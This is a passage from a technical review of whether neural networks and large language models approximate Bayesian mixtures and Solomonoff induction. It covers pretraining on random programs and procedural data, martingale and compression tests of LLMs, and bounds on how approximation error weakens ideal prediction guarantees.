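The researchers call the bound "rather loose". It counts only one program per sequence, whereas M adds up every program that prints the sequence, including any shorter ones that the clean-up didn't find. M would therefore also beat the bound, by an unknown amount. The entropy of M is unknown too, so nobody can subtract it from a network's loss to find the divergence, as they can for coins. A network could beat the bound by a wide margin and still be far from Solomonoff induction.

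There are also good reasons to expect a gap. Training covered 64 million sequences. Under uniform sampling, any particular series of ten instructions begins one program in 282 million, so about four in five of these series would never have begun a program in training. For sequences that only longer programs can print, the network's predictions depend on how it generalises, which the log-loss proof doesn't cover. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that neural networks seem to favour simple functions from the start, which could help them generalise as Solomonoff induction would.

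The network's fixed depth is another limit, because a program may run for hundreds of steps between two printed symbols, but the network has to predict the second symbol in a single forward pass. Grau-Moya and colleagues estimate that directly approximating the capped prior would take about as many layers as the programs have steps, and enough width to follow many programs in parallel. Their large transformer had six layers, and the programs ran for 1,000 steps. They cite a proof that a transformer can simulate T steps of any finite automaton with depth proportional to log T, but no such shortcut is known for arbitrary programs. Letting a model write out intermediate steps would give it more sequential computation, but these networks could not do that.

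### Transfer to algorithmic tasks

Grau-Moya and colleagues also trained networks on fifteen algorithmic tasks from several levels of the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks problems by the kind of memory they require. Checking whether a string has an even number of b's requires only a fixed number of states, reversing a string requires a stack, and adding binary numbers requires a tape. Each sequence was a series of solved examples, and the networks were scored only on their predictions of the answers. A single network had to learn all fifteen tasks and work out from the examples which task a sequence came from. The large transformer did best by a clear margin, but transformers again failed on sequences longer than those in training.

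One test for universality used networks trained only on BrainPhoque output. If they had learned something like Solomonoff induction, they should also predict other computable sources reasonably well. On the fifteen tasks, transformers showed the most transfer, which the researchers describe as "a small increase in accuracy". The researchers also trained networks on a two-symbol version of the program data and tested them on the Markov sources, where LSTMs transferred best.

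Grau-Moya and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks had learned a broad set of reusable patterns. That seems right, but the patterns could be quite basic. On the Markov sources, the networks were compared with a predictor that guesses uniformly, which a network could beat just by counting how often each symbol had appeared. The comparison also lacked a network trained on simpler synthetic data, which might have transferred just as well. The researchers acknowledge they can't guarantee that their networks have the universality of Solomonoff induction.

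### Random networks as a data source

*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) replaces the random programs with random neural networks. Its generator starts with simple noise, passes it through an LSTM with random weights, and can pass the output through further random LSTMs. Each pass adds structure that a predictor could learn. A transformer trains on about 20 million of these sequences, each 512 characters long.

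Bloem proves that enough passes can imitate any fixed number of steps of a universal machine. An LSTM with suitable weights can carry out one step, and random weights have a positive chance of being close enough. But the guarantee weakens with every step. If the chance were as high as one in a million, each step would add about 20 bits to the limit on regret, and 100 steps would add 2,000 bits. A sequence of 512 characters has only 4,096 bits. The proof therefore does little to explain how the networks perform in practice.

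Without training them further, Bloem tested the transformers on text and code, including Wikipedia, a German book and the source code of Linux. He compared them with a Markov model that counts which characters followed the last few characters (at most five) in the same 512-character context. The transformers predicted the real data substantially better than the Markov model, and larger ones did better still. They failed to beat the Markov model on most of the synthetic tests, including one in which six random bits are followed by the same bits in reverse order. A predictor close to Solomonoff induction should solve that test easily. Bloem concedes that calling his method universal is "a slight overstatement".

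The random LSTMs also produced better training data than Grau-Moya and colleagues' universal machine, even when the machine ran long enough to take a similar amount of time per sample. One possible reason is that LSTMs run efficiently on graphics processors, so they do more computation in the same time. Another is that they happen to produce patterns more like those in text. If the second reason is right, a source can be useful because its prior suits the test data, even if it is far from universal.

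When Bloem trained further on Wikipedia or Linux code, the transformer reached its best performance about a million sequences earlier than a network that started from random weights. Both ended up at a similar level, and with a higher learning rate they converged to the same value. The million sequences saved don't include the 20 million synthetic sequences used for pretraining, so the method saves computation only if the pretrained network is reused for many later tasks.

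### Procedural data before ordinary text

Other researchers warm up a language model on far less data, from much simpler programs, before training it on text. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) generated data with short procedures such as sorting a list, removing duplicates, matching brackets and updating a cellular automaton (a row of cells that change according to their neighbours). The warm-up used only 0.1–0.3% as many tokens (units of text) as the main training.

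Warmed-up models needed only 55% of the data to match the loss of ordinary models on web text, 67% on computer code and 86% on mathematics. The gains persisted in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Jiang and colleagues also trained small two-layer transformers to retrieve one value from a list of 30 pairs. A warm-up on brackets raised accuracy from about 10% to 98%. When the researchers shuffled the symbols within the procedural sequences, the benefit on such tasks disappeared, so it came from the structure of the sequences and not just from extra training or symbol frequencies. They also cite a companion study in which procedural data helped vision models.

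Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, using models with up to 7 billion parameters and up to 100 billion tokens of ordinary training data. The table shows results for 3-billion-parameter models after 21 billion tokens, averaged over four mixtures of training data. Changes are relative to models without a warm-up. The first column of numbers is the average over ten standard benchmarks, and the last is the loss when the model repeats a list of nouns from earlier in the text (lower is better).

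| Warm-up data | Benchmarks (points) | Grammar test (points) | Repetition loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interleaved brackets | +1.3 | +0.5 | −0.063 |
| Brackets with matching markers | +0.9 | +0.6 | −0.044 |
| Neural cellular automata | +1.2 | +1.3 | −0.082 |
| Removing duplicates | −7.2 | −2.3 | +0.587 |

A warm-up of the same length on ordinary text changed the benchmark average by only 0.2 points. The gain from interleaved brackets lasted through 100 billion tokens but was smaller in the 7-billion-parameter model, at 0.6 points on average. On one data mixture, a warmed-up 3-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher after 63 billion tokens than one without the warm-up did after 84 billion. Most of these results come from a single training run per setting, so differences of a few tenths of a point are weak evidence.

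The result for removing duplicates is puzzling, because Jiang and colleagues had found that removing duplicates was one of the best procedures for both text and code. The length of the warm-up may explain the difference. Jiang and colleagues used about 2 million procedural tokens in their main comparison, whereas Yamaguchi and colleagues used about 1 billion. Jiang and colleagues had noticed that more procedural data didn't always help, and a model trained on 500 times as many tokens from one narrow procedure may learn patterns that are hard to undo. Neither group tested this explanation.

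Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the bracket warm-up lowered the repetition loss in all twelve combinations of model size and training data, but reliably improved grammar scores in only one. This gives little support to earlier researchers' suggestion that bracket data helps by preparing a model for the nested structure of grammar. Yamaguchi and colleagues argue that the useful procedures all teach a model to find a specific earlier position in a sequence. Removing duplicates, by contrast, requires only a record of which symbols have appeared.

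If they are right, procedural data gives language models a reusable skill, and a universal prior isn't needed to explain the benefit. Matching brackets helped about as much as running cellular automata, though it is a far narrower kind of computation. Neither group's warm-up data included random programs from a universal machine, so it is unknown whether such programs would help a large language model more than brackets do.

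## Are large language models approximately Bayesian or Solomonoff predictors?

Large language models are trained on a mixture of recipes, court rulings, source code, chess games and other documents. Each document has its own subject and format, which the model has to infer from the text so far. If each kind of document is treated as a task, ordinary pretraining is meta-training with unlabelled tasks, and the proof that the Bayesian mixture ξ minimises expected log-loss applies to it.

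Xie and colleagues formalized this idea in 2021. According to the 2026 review by Genewein and colleagues, they modelled pretraining data as a mixture of hidden Markov models and described in-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference. On this account, the examples in a prompt are evidence about the task. "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo" fits both a list of capitals and a list of largest cities, so an ideal predictor would split its prediction for Turkey between Ankara and Istanbul. Adding "Australia: Canberra" rules out largest cities, and the prediction shifts to Ankara.

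The account also implies limits on prompting. A prompt of 70 heads and 30 tails can prepare an ideal coin predictor for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, but no prompt can prepare an ideal predictor for a task that has zero probability under its prior. Genewein and colleagues also point out that, for most priors, no prompt can prepare it for an even mix of two different tasks, because more evidence pushes the posterior towards one of them.

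### Why the claim is hard to test

For simulated coins, researchers can list the tasks, calculate ξ and compare it with the network, but they can't list the tasks or calculate ξ for internet text. Without a list of tasks, they can't tell where the training distribution ends. When a model handles an unfamiliar problem well, its training data may have covered something similar, or the architecture may happen to generalise in the right way. Genewein and colleagues regard separating these explanations as an open problem.

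The claim that a language model is approximately Bayesian is testable only if we restrict the set of tasks. Any probability distribution over text is a Bayesian mixture if we count the whole distribution as one task, so every language model is Bayesian for some set of tasks. A test has to specify a narrower set, such as all sources that produce each observation independently from one fixed distribution.

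### The martingale test

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, test that narrower claim without knowing the prior. They start from exchangeability, which means every ordering of the same observations has the same probability. Tosses of a coin with a fixed but unknown bias are exchangeable. Bruno de Finetti proved that a predictor treats an infinite sequence as exchangeable exactly when it predicts as a Bayesian would under some prior over fixed sources. So a predictor that violates exchangeability cannot be Bayesian under any such prior.

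Exchangeability implies the martingale property: the average of tomorrow's predictions must equal today's. In the 80/20 mix of fair and biased coins, the ideal predictor gives heads a probability of 0.737 after three heads. Its next prediction will be 0.790 if the fourth toss lands heads and 0.590 if it lands tails. The average, weighted by how likely each outcome is, is

0.737 × 0.790 + 0.263 × 0.590 = 0.737.

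The left side is the probability that the fifth toss lands heads, calculated before the fourth toss. If order doesn't matter, the fifth toss must have the same probability of heads as the fourth.

Now suppose a model also starts at 0.737 but moves to 0.85 after a head and 0.65 after a tail. The weighted average is 0.797, so simulating the next toss and conditioning on the result would raise the model's forecast by six percentage points on average, although the model has learned nothing about the coin. Falck and colleagues call this an introspective hallucination. They give the example of a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and uses a language model to simulate the rest. If the model violates exchangeability, its forecast for a patient can depend on whether it simulates that patient first or last.

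Passing the martingale test is weak evidence of good inference, because a model that always gives heads a probability of 1/2 passes without learning anything from the flips.

### Violations in language models

Falck and colleagues gave each model a list of observations and had it generate many continuations. They checked whether the average generated value stayed constant along the continuation. They also checked whether a generated value was as strongly related to distant values as to its neighbour, as it should be for coin tosses linked only by the coin's unknown bias. They ran the same procedure on an exact Bayesian model for comparison and calculated the range in which 95% of its results fell.

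| Data | Observed | Generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin with bias 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 | 50 | 25 | Mostly within the range, except GPT-4 at 0.3 and 0.5 |
| The same coins | 50 | 100 | More frequent violations |
| Gaussian numbers with mean −1 | 100 | 50 | Clear violations in every model tested except GPT-3.5 |
| Patients' symptoms and diagnoses, in words | 80 | 40 | Violations in both models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

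The other models were Llama 2, Mistral and two sizes of GPT-3. Another test measured how quickly the models' uncertainty about a fair coin shrank as they saw more tosses. Quadrupling the number of tosses roughly halves the spread of an exact Bayesian's estimates. The spread shrank more slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate. Falck and colleagues conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning in language models is Bayesian.

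The results on long continuations are the least surprising. If a model has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, for example by switching to another format, the chance of at least one error is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. Falck and colleagues make this point, so they relied mainly on short continuations and removed outliers.

They also suggest that instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than the larger GPT-3 on coins. That would fit the theory, because the argument for ξ covers only log-loss on the pretraining data, and later training can move a model away from the optimum for that loss.

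A more basic difficulty is that text often isn't exchangeable. A column of numbers on a web page may follow a trend or come from a source that changes, and a good predictor of web pages should allow for this. Even exact Bayesian predictors fail the martingale test on changing sources. In the Mess3 source that Shai and colleagues used, after a first A the ideal predictor gives a probability of 0.67 that the next symbol is A, but only 0.62 that the one after it is, because the hidden state may have changed by then. Language models' failures on the test therefore count against Bayesian inference over fixed sources, but don't rule it out over a wider set that includes changing ones. A model with such a prior would still be unsuitable for simulating patients in a trial.

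Genewein and colleagues reply that the meta-learning theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only at the optimum of the training objective, so the violations reveal an approximation gap and don't refute the theory. This is correct, but it also means the theory alone doesn't predict how Bayesian any actual language model is. The martingale test is valuable because it can reveal part of the gap even though nobody knows ξ. Its published results here come from models released between 2020 and 2023, so they don't show how far current models deviate from Bayesian behaviour.

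### Compression of images and sound

Low log-loss is equivalent to good compression, so researchers have also looked for indirect evidence in how well language models compress unfamiliar data. In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang and colleagues used text-trained models with frozen weights to compress text, images and audio. The table below shows some of their results, as reproduced in the review by Genewein and colleagues. Each number is the compressed size as a percentage of the original, and the last column adds the model's size to that of the compressed images.

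| Compressor | Text | Images | Audio | Images, with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip (general-purpose) | 48.1 | 68.6 | 38.5 | 68.6 |
| PNG (for images) | 80.6 | 61.7 | 37.6 | 61.7 |
| FLAC (for audio) | 88.9 | 60.9 | 30.3 | 60.9 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million weights | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 216.5 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 1,453.4 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,048.0 |

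Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, compressed images to 48.0% of their original size, compared with 61.7% for PNG, and audio to 21.0%, compared with 30.3% for FLAC. Because its weights were fixed, it had to learn the regularities in each image or recording while processing it. We would expect a predictor with a broad prior to show this kind of in-context learning on data very different from ordinary text.

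The compressed sizes in this comparison don't include the model. Chinchilla's weights take up about 140 gigabytes, compared with only one gigabyte for the test files. At these rates, Chinchilla would have to compress about a terabyte of images before the space it saved over PNG made up for the size of its weights. All the compressors also worked on chunks of 2,048 bytes, which suited the language models' limited context but kept the conventional programs from using repetitions further apart than that.

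Anyone who claims that a language model has found a short description of the data has to count the model's weights as part of that description, as in Kolmogorov complexity. But the claim that a model adapts to new kinds of data doesn't depend on the model's size, because its weights were fixed before it received that data.

Transfer also seems to depend on scale. The small text-trained transformer in the table more than doubled the size of images and audio when used to compress them. In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained small models on 165 gigabytes of text, images, audio or combinations of them. Counting the model's size, their best model compressed new audio to 49% of its original size, compared with 54% for FLAC. But the models generally transferred poorly to types of data they had not been trained on.

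Genewein and colleagues infer that broad transfer appears between about 20 million and a billion weights, though the training data may matter too. If they are right, log-loss training doesn't produce a general-purpose predictor at every size. The large models' prior still can't be identified from their results, because many different priors would favour the smooth areas and repeated shapes that make images compressible.

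### Wan and Mei's construction

Wan and Mei (2025) argue that next-token prediction in language models approximates Solomonoff induction, the ideal predictor that weights all programs by their length. In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) disagree with the strongest form of this claim but describe the construction in detail.

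The idea is to turn a language model into a family of programs. Arithmetic coding compresses a text x to about −log₂ π(x) bits. A universal machine can recover x from a program that combines this code with the model, a decoder and a random seed. Adding up the weights of these programs for all seeds s gives a computable stand-in for Solomonoff's prior:

M̄(x) = Σₛ 2^(−ℓ(pₛ)) ≤ M(x).

Here pₛ is the program with seed s and ℓ(pₛ) is its length. M̄ can't exceed M, because M also includes every other program that prints x. When training lowers the model's loss on x, the programs pₛ get shorter and M̄(x) rises.

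A rising lower bound doesn't show that M̄ is close to M. If the model and decoder take c bits to describe, the general bound on a mixture's regret implies that Solomonoff induction's total log loss exceeds the language model's by at most c bits. This limits how much worse M can be than the language model, but not how far apart their predictions are. It also holds for every computable predictor, including one that gives each symbol the same probability whatever came before. For Chinchilla, c could be about a trillion bits unless its weights have a much shorter description. Zenil and colleagues note that a later version of Wan and Mei's paper states the missing step, that M̄ is already approximately equal to M, as an assumption.

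Zenil and colleagues accept that a network could learn a limited form of Solomonoff induction, but they deny that low log-loss guarantees it. They argue that log-loss rewards agreement with the training data and contains no term that weights programs by length, so any preference for short programs has to come from the data, the architecture or the training process. This agrees with the proof for ξ, in which the task distribution supplies the prior.

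Genewein and colleagues also rely on the training data as well as the objective. They argue that code, mathematics and literature together form a heavily biased but approximately universal source. However, the theorem of Grau-Moya and colleagues requires every finite program to have positive probability, and the review concedes that even vast collections of human text don't cover the outputs of all programs. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about how close text-trained models come to the ideal.

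### An ideal predictor that can be trained

Even a perfect language model would make different predictions from Solomonoff induction that starts with no data. The language model has already seen a large part of the internet, so it should predict the next English sentence far better. Young (2026) argues in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that the standard theory describes prediction at test time but does not naturally account for training on a dataset.

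One could join all the training documents into a single string and let Solomonoff induction continue it. Young objects that joining them adds information that isn't in the documents. For example, if someone had sorted them alphabetically, the predictor would learn the sorting rule too.

Young's alternative keeps a probability distribution over universal machines, which we can think of as programming languages. Each machine U has an initial weight H(U) and its own Solomonoff prior P_U. After a training document x, the machine's weight becomes proportional to H(U) P_U(x). Training on English therefore favours languages in which English text has short programs, and the predictor uses the new weights for the next document. Young proves that the complexity of a dataset's true source limits the total excess error, so its average per document goes to zero as the dataset grows.

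Young also proves that hierarchical predictors and ordinary Solomonoff predictors form the same class, so any hierarchical mixture is equivalent to Solomonoff induction for some choice of universal machine. Saying that a trained model approximates Solomonoff induction therefore makes sense if training is taken to have chosen the machine. But a claim about *some* universal machine is also much harder to refute, because a suitable machine can favour almost any data. Young's results concern an ideal predictor, so they aren't evidence that a language model approximates it.

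In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2026) give another reason why a trained model should differ from the universal prior. They consider tasks where a checker can verify any proposed answer, such as proofs or programs with tests. A universal solver could eventually find the answer by trying everything, so learning helps only by making it faster. They prove that the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up is at most the complexity of the source of the training data. Such a solver would have nothing to learn from data drawn from the universal prior. This doesn't conflict with Grau-Moya and colleagues' training on random programs, because a neural network doesn't start as a universal solver. But it suggests that much of the value of human text comes from how it differs from a universal source.

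### Tests against small exact mixtures

Zenil and colleagues object to treating good compression as evidence of Solomonoff prediction, because a predictor can compress well by using only repetition and frequencies. Counting patterns in the binary digits of π does not distinguish them from fair coin tosses, yet a short program can print them. A better test would compare a predictor's performance on sequences that look equally random statistically but whose shortest programs differ greatly in length.

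One experiment used 48 binary sequences generated by simple rules. Each method received 16 bits of a sequence and predicted the next 64. A small transformer trained only on those 16 bits was right 54% of the time, while a predictor that averaged all the candidate rules consistent with them, weighted equally, was right 75% of the time. The comparison shows the advantage of having the right list of candidates, but it has little bearing on language models because this transformer had no pretraining from which to learn such a list. Weighting the rules by program length, as Solomonoff induction would, lowered the averaging predictor's accuracy to 65%.

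In a more relevant test, the researchers had 26 actual language-model checkpoints, with 0.8 to 35 billion weights, predict sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. They compared the models with a three-symbol version of KT, the simple counting predictor inside PTW and CTW. A Bayesian mixture that gives KT a prior weight of 1/10 can never trail it by more than log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. On their worst 24-digit sequences, the best checkpoint trailed KT by 4.5 bits, the median by 36.5 and the worst by 128.

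These numbers alone don't rule out a Bayesian mixture. A mixture that puts less weight on the counting predictor could lose more bits relative to it, and Solomonoff's prior may give that predictor a weight below 1/10. Still, uniform guessing loses only 38 bits on any sequence of 24 such digits, so the worst checkpoint lost at least 90 bits more than a predictor that ignores the data.

The researchers also extended the test to 256 digits for six models. For three of them, the excess loss levelled off at about 7 to 13 bits, as expected for a mixture with a smaller weight on the counting predictor. For the other three, it kept growing. The excess loss of a mixture that includes the counting predictor can't grow forever, but 256 digits are too few to show whether the growth would eventually stop.

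The researchers ignored any probability the models gave to symbols other than digits, up to 83% in one case, and rescaled the rest. Some of their results also depended on how they presented the digits. On a separate measure of whether models favour simple sequences, larger Qwen models seemed to come closer to a program-weighted mixture, but most of that trend disappeared when they put spaces between the digits. They conclude that the test establishes no effect of model size in either direction.

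The models also gave probability to continuations that none of the 177,591 listed rules could produce. This is unsurprising because the list contains only deterministic rules, and nothing about training on text should limit a model's predictions for a string of digits to those rules.

Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, compared models with a richer exact mixture. They ran all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions on a very simple universal machine, gave shorter programs more weight, and calculated the exact posterior prediction for each test problem. The models received examples of a program's inputs and outputs, or the beginning of its output, and had to predict what came next.

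The best model answered 92% of the questions correctly, but of the 46 models whose probabilities were available, 45 were further from the exact posterior than a predictor that picks its next keystroke at random. A model can answer correctly and still be far from the posterior, because the distance is measured between whole distributions. If the posterior gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a model that gives the first answer 0.99 is correct more often than not but is further from the posterior than an even split would be. Larger models gave more correct answers but were no closer to the posterior.

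Ozelim and Zenil warn against treating this gap as evidence of irrationality. The prompt specified that one fixed program had produced the examples, but it didn't describe the machine or the prior. A perfectly Bayesian model with a different prior would therefore also miss the target. The researchers also selected the test problems by length and difficulty, so their exact posterior isn't the best predictor for the selected set.

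Ozelim and Zenil tried to avoid choosing a prior by summing each model's log-loss on the true continuation. The true program is deterministic and has no loss, so the usual bound on a Bayesian mixture's regret, log₂(1/w) bits, where w is the prior weight on the true program, also bounds the mixture's total loss. The loss exceeded 10 bits in 87% of about 24,000 sequences, so any prior that explains the model's predictions must give the true program a weight below 1/1,024. A broad prior over programs could still fit this result, because it spreads its weight over many programs. Describing the machine and its prior in the prompt would help distinguish an unsuitable prior from faulty updating. Ozelim and Zenil call this a necessary control but have not yet run it.

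## How much of the ideal guarantee survives approximation?

No trained network matches the Bayesian mixture ξ exactly, and guarantees proved for ξ don't automatically extend to a network that comes close. In their 2026 review, Genewein and colleagues list bounds for imperfect training among the open problems. Li and Teng have since proved several such bounds. A network close to ξ performs almost as well as ξ on average, but it can still fail badly on a rare task.

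Suppose the network's expected log-loss over a whole sequence is at most η bits above the minimum, or equivalently, D(ξ ‖ π) ≤ η. Li and Teng measure the network's prediction error on a task μ by S(μ, π), the summed squared error from Solomonoff's convergence theorem, with the network's predictions in place of the ideal ones.

### The guarantee for a single task

If μ has weight w in training, the ideal mixture's error S(μ, ξ) is at most 0.693 log₂(1/w). For the network, Li and Teng prove that

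S(μ, π) ≤ 1.10 [log₂(1/w) + η/w].

The total is finite even over an endless sequence, so the network's predictions still converge to the true ones on every task with positive weight. But the added term can be much larger than the logarithm. For a task that makes up about one in a million training sequences (w = 2⁻²⁰) and a network with η = 0.01, the logarithm is 20 and the added term is about 10,486.

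A short argument shows where η/w comes from. Averaged over the pasts that ξ produces, the summed squared distance between the network's predictions and ξ's is at most 0.693η. Since ξ(x) ≥ w μ(x), no past is more than 1/w times as probable under μ as under ξ. Averaged over μ's pasts, the distance is therefore at most 0.693η/w. The distance from ξ to μ is at most 0.693 log₂(1/w), and the triangle inequality combines the two:

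S(μ, π) ≤ 0.693 [√log₂(1/w) + √(η/w)]².

In the example, this limits the error to about 7,917, compared with 13.9 for ξ. Li and Teng developed and drafted all their proofs with AI tools, then checked and revised them. The main arguments are short enough to verify by hand.

### Failure after a rare beginning

A tighter proof would not remove the η/w term. Li and Teng construct a predictor that is almost perfect on average but fails on one task. They do this by making its predictions bad after an opening sequence that is rare in training but always occurs in that task.

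For example, suppose there are 2²⁰ equally likely tasks, each of which outputs its own 20-digit binary code and then zeros forever. The mixture ξ predicts each digit of the code with probability 1/2 and then predicts zeros with certainty. Suppose also that a network matches ξ's predictions everywhere except after one particular code, where it gives 0 and 1 equal probability for the next 10,485 symbols.

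Each of the 10,485 spoiled predictions adds one bit of loss, but only one training sequence in 1,048,576 reaches them, so the total expected loss rises by 10,485 / 1,048,576, or just under 0.01 bits. On the affected task, the first 20 symbols describe it completely, but the network then guesses at random for more than 10,000 symbols. Each of these guesses adds 1/2 to the squared error, so the total rises from 10 to about 5,252.

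For the universal mixture ξ, Li and Teng prove that on infinitely many tasks μ, some predictor within η of ξ has an error of order η·2^K(μ), where K(μ) is the length of the task's shortest description. They build these tasks from strings with no short description, because the universal mixture gives such strings very little probability. To guarantee good predictions on a source with a 1,000-bit description, training would have to reduce the excess loss to around 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ bits.

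The construction shows only that a low average loss can't rule out such a network, not that gradient descent would produce one. A more natural shortcut, predicting from the single best explanation of the data instead of averaging over all of them, can also greatly weaken the guarantee. Poland and Hutter (2005) studied this shortcut in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*. Under the minimum description length (MDL) principle, the best explanation is the one with the shortest combined description of the model and the data. For one version of this method, the bound on squared error is 1/w + ln(1/w), compared with ln(1/w) for the mixture.

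Their example has N equally likely tasks. One prints ones forever, and each of the others switches from ones to zeros at its own time. Suppose the true task is the one that never switches. At each step, the MDL predictor finds one explanation for a switch now and one for another 1. Both have the same weight, so it gives each symbol a probability of 1/2. With N = 2²⁰, this continues for over a million steps and the total error reaches about 524,000. The mixture also accounts for how many tasks continue with a 1, and its total error is only about 1.3. Unlike Li and Teng's spoiled network, the MDL predictor is far from ξ on average too. *Prediction Under Imperfect Compression* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) develops a theory for when the search for the shortest description is itself only approximate.

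Each step adds at most 2 to the squared error, so the total over 256 steps can't exceed 512. In the example with w = 2⁻²⁰, the limit of 7,917 therefore has no effect until the sequence is about 4,000 symbols long.

Predictions can still fail in short sequences. In a sequence of 256 symbols, a network could predict all 236 symbols after one of the codes badly and add only 0.0002 bits to its expected loss. A gap of 0.014 bits, about the size that Genewein and colleagues report for networks trained on changing coins, would be enough to allow this failure on 64 tasks.

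### The average over training tasks

If test tasks occur as often as they did in training, the network's average excess error is at most 0.693η. For η = 0.01 that is 0.007, and the spoiled network's actual average excess is 0.005. Li and Teng derive this limit from an exact identity:

Σ w(μ) S(μ, π) = Σ w(μ) S(μ, ξ) + S(ξ, π).

The identity holds because ξ's prediction is the posterior average of the tasks' predictions. The mean squared distance from a set of numbers to any point is their variance plus the squared distance from that point to their mean. In the 80/20 mix of fair and biased coins, ξ gives heads a probability of 0.737 after three heads. If a network gives 0.70 instead, its mean squared distance from the true biases is 0.0386 + 0.0014 = 0.0400. The first term is the variance, which no predictor can avoid, and the second is the error added by the approximation.

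The identity also implies that, with η = 0.01, tasks on which the network's summed squared distance from ξ is 1 or more make up at most 0.7% of the training distribution. But a universal prior spreads a total weight of 1 over infinitely many tasks, so all but a finite number of them together make up less than 0.7%. The limit therefore does not rule out errors this large on all of those tasks.

The same kind of identity holds for log-loss but fails for squared Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of probabilities. Suppose one task always produces 1 and has weight 3/4, and another always produces 0 and has weight 1/4. The average squared Hellinger distance for the first prediction is smallest when 1 is given probability 0.9, but ξ gives it 0.75. The guarantee for the average therefore depends on how we measure error.

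### An error in the published decomposition

In their review, Genewein and colleagues split the network's loss on a single source μ into three parts. The first two are the entropy of μ and the divergence from μ to the ideal mixture. They give the third as the divergence from the mixture to the network, D(ξ ‖ π) in the notation used here. For a single source, this last term is wrong. Writing the loss as a sum of logarithms gives

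E_μ[−log₂ π(x)] = H(μ) + D(μ ‖ ξ) + Σ μ(x) log₂ [ξ(x) / π(x)].

The last term averages over sequences from μ, whereas D(ξ ‖ π) averages over sequences from the whole mixture. They become equal only when we average the equation over all tasks, weighted by the prior.

On the affected task, the published equation understates the spoiled network's excess loss over the mixture by a factor of about a million. The task's entropy is zero, the mixture loses 20 bits, and the network loses 10,485 bits more than the mixture. The network's total loss is therefore 10,505 bits, but the equation gives 20.01.

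Unlike a divergence, the correct term can also be negative. On the next toss, the network that predicts 0.70 after three heads does better than ξ by about 0.058 bits if the coin is fair, and worse by about 0.048 bits if it is biased.

The error is easy to correct, but the correction changes the conclusion. Read literally, the published equation would mean that a network with a small divergence from Solomonoff's predictor has a small excess loss on every computable source. The corrected equation guarantees this only on average over the prior. Li and Teng state the averaged version correctly.

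### Test tasks that differ from training

People rarely use a network on exactly the mix of tasks it was trained on. Li and Teng therefore consider a test distribution in which no task is more than C times as common as in training. Relative to the Bayesian mixture of the test tasks, the network's average excess error is at most

0.693 [√log₂ C + √(Cη)]².

Setting C = 1 gives the result for the training average, and setting C = 1/w gives the limit for a single task. For a network with η = 0.01, tested only on one family of tasks and with the family's tasks in their training proportions, the limits are:

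| Family's share of training | C | Limit on excess squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.007 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 10 | 3.2 |
| 1% | 100 | 8.9 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 27.7 |
| 2⁻²⁰ | 1,048,576 | 7,917 |

Li and Teng use the theorem to justify targeted sampling. If designers raise an important family's share of training to λ, the limit on the network's error for that family depends on log₂(1/λ) and η/λ, regardless of how rare the family was before. Raising the share from 2⁻²⁰ to 1% reduces this limit from 7,917 to 8.9. This assumes that the network still comes within 0.01 bits of the new mixture, which may be harder to learn. Reducing the limit doesn't prove that the actual error falls, because the network may already have predicted the family well.

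The same calculation applies to fine-tuning on new tasks while replaying some of the original data. If 90% of the fine-tuning data is new and 10% is replayed, the limits are about 0.2 on the new tasks and 3.2 on the old ones. Without replay, the theorem gives no limit on the old tasks, because they no longer have any weight in training.

Li and Teng also suggest changing the loss so that training minimises the excess loss of the worst category. This requires a category label for every training sequence, but the network doesn't need the labels at test time. A category with an excess loss of η has an average excess squared error of at most 0.693η, however rare it is. The network could still predict poorly on rare tasks within a category.

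Without labels, training could average the square of each sequence's log-loss, which penalises rare large losses more heavily. The added term in the single-task bound then grows with √(η/w) instead of η/w, where η is now the excess in squared loss. The bound also gains a term that grows with the logarithm of the sequence length. The ideal predictor for this loss is no longer ξ, but for binary sequences of 256 symbols it gives every sequence at least 1/512 of the probability that ξ does, so its log-loss is at most 9 bits higher than ξ's. Li and Teng have not tested either change experimentally.

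### The choice of universal machine

The choice of universal machine makes only a limited difference to exact Solomonoff induction. If switching machines changes the length of any source's shortest description by at most c bits, it adds a term proportional to c to the bound on total error.

For a network within η of the ideal, the added term is on the order of c + 4^c η. One factor of 2^c comes from the change in program lengths, and the other from rescaling each machine's prior so that its weights add up to 1. Even with c = 20, which is very short for a translation program, 4^c is about 1.1 trillion, so with η = 0.01 the second term is about 11 billion. Li and Teng acknowledge that these constants may be large. They are only upper limits, and the actual added term for a particular pair of machines could be much smaller.

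This weakens a practical argument for training on random programs. Grau-Moya and colleagues proved that favouring interesting programs is equivalent to using a different universal machine, so the ideal predictor is still universal. But a network that only approximates that predictor has no useful guarantee on the original machine's tasks unless η is below about 4^−c.

### Finite training data

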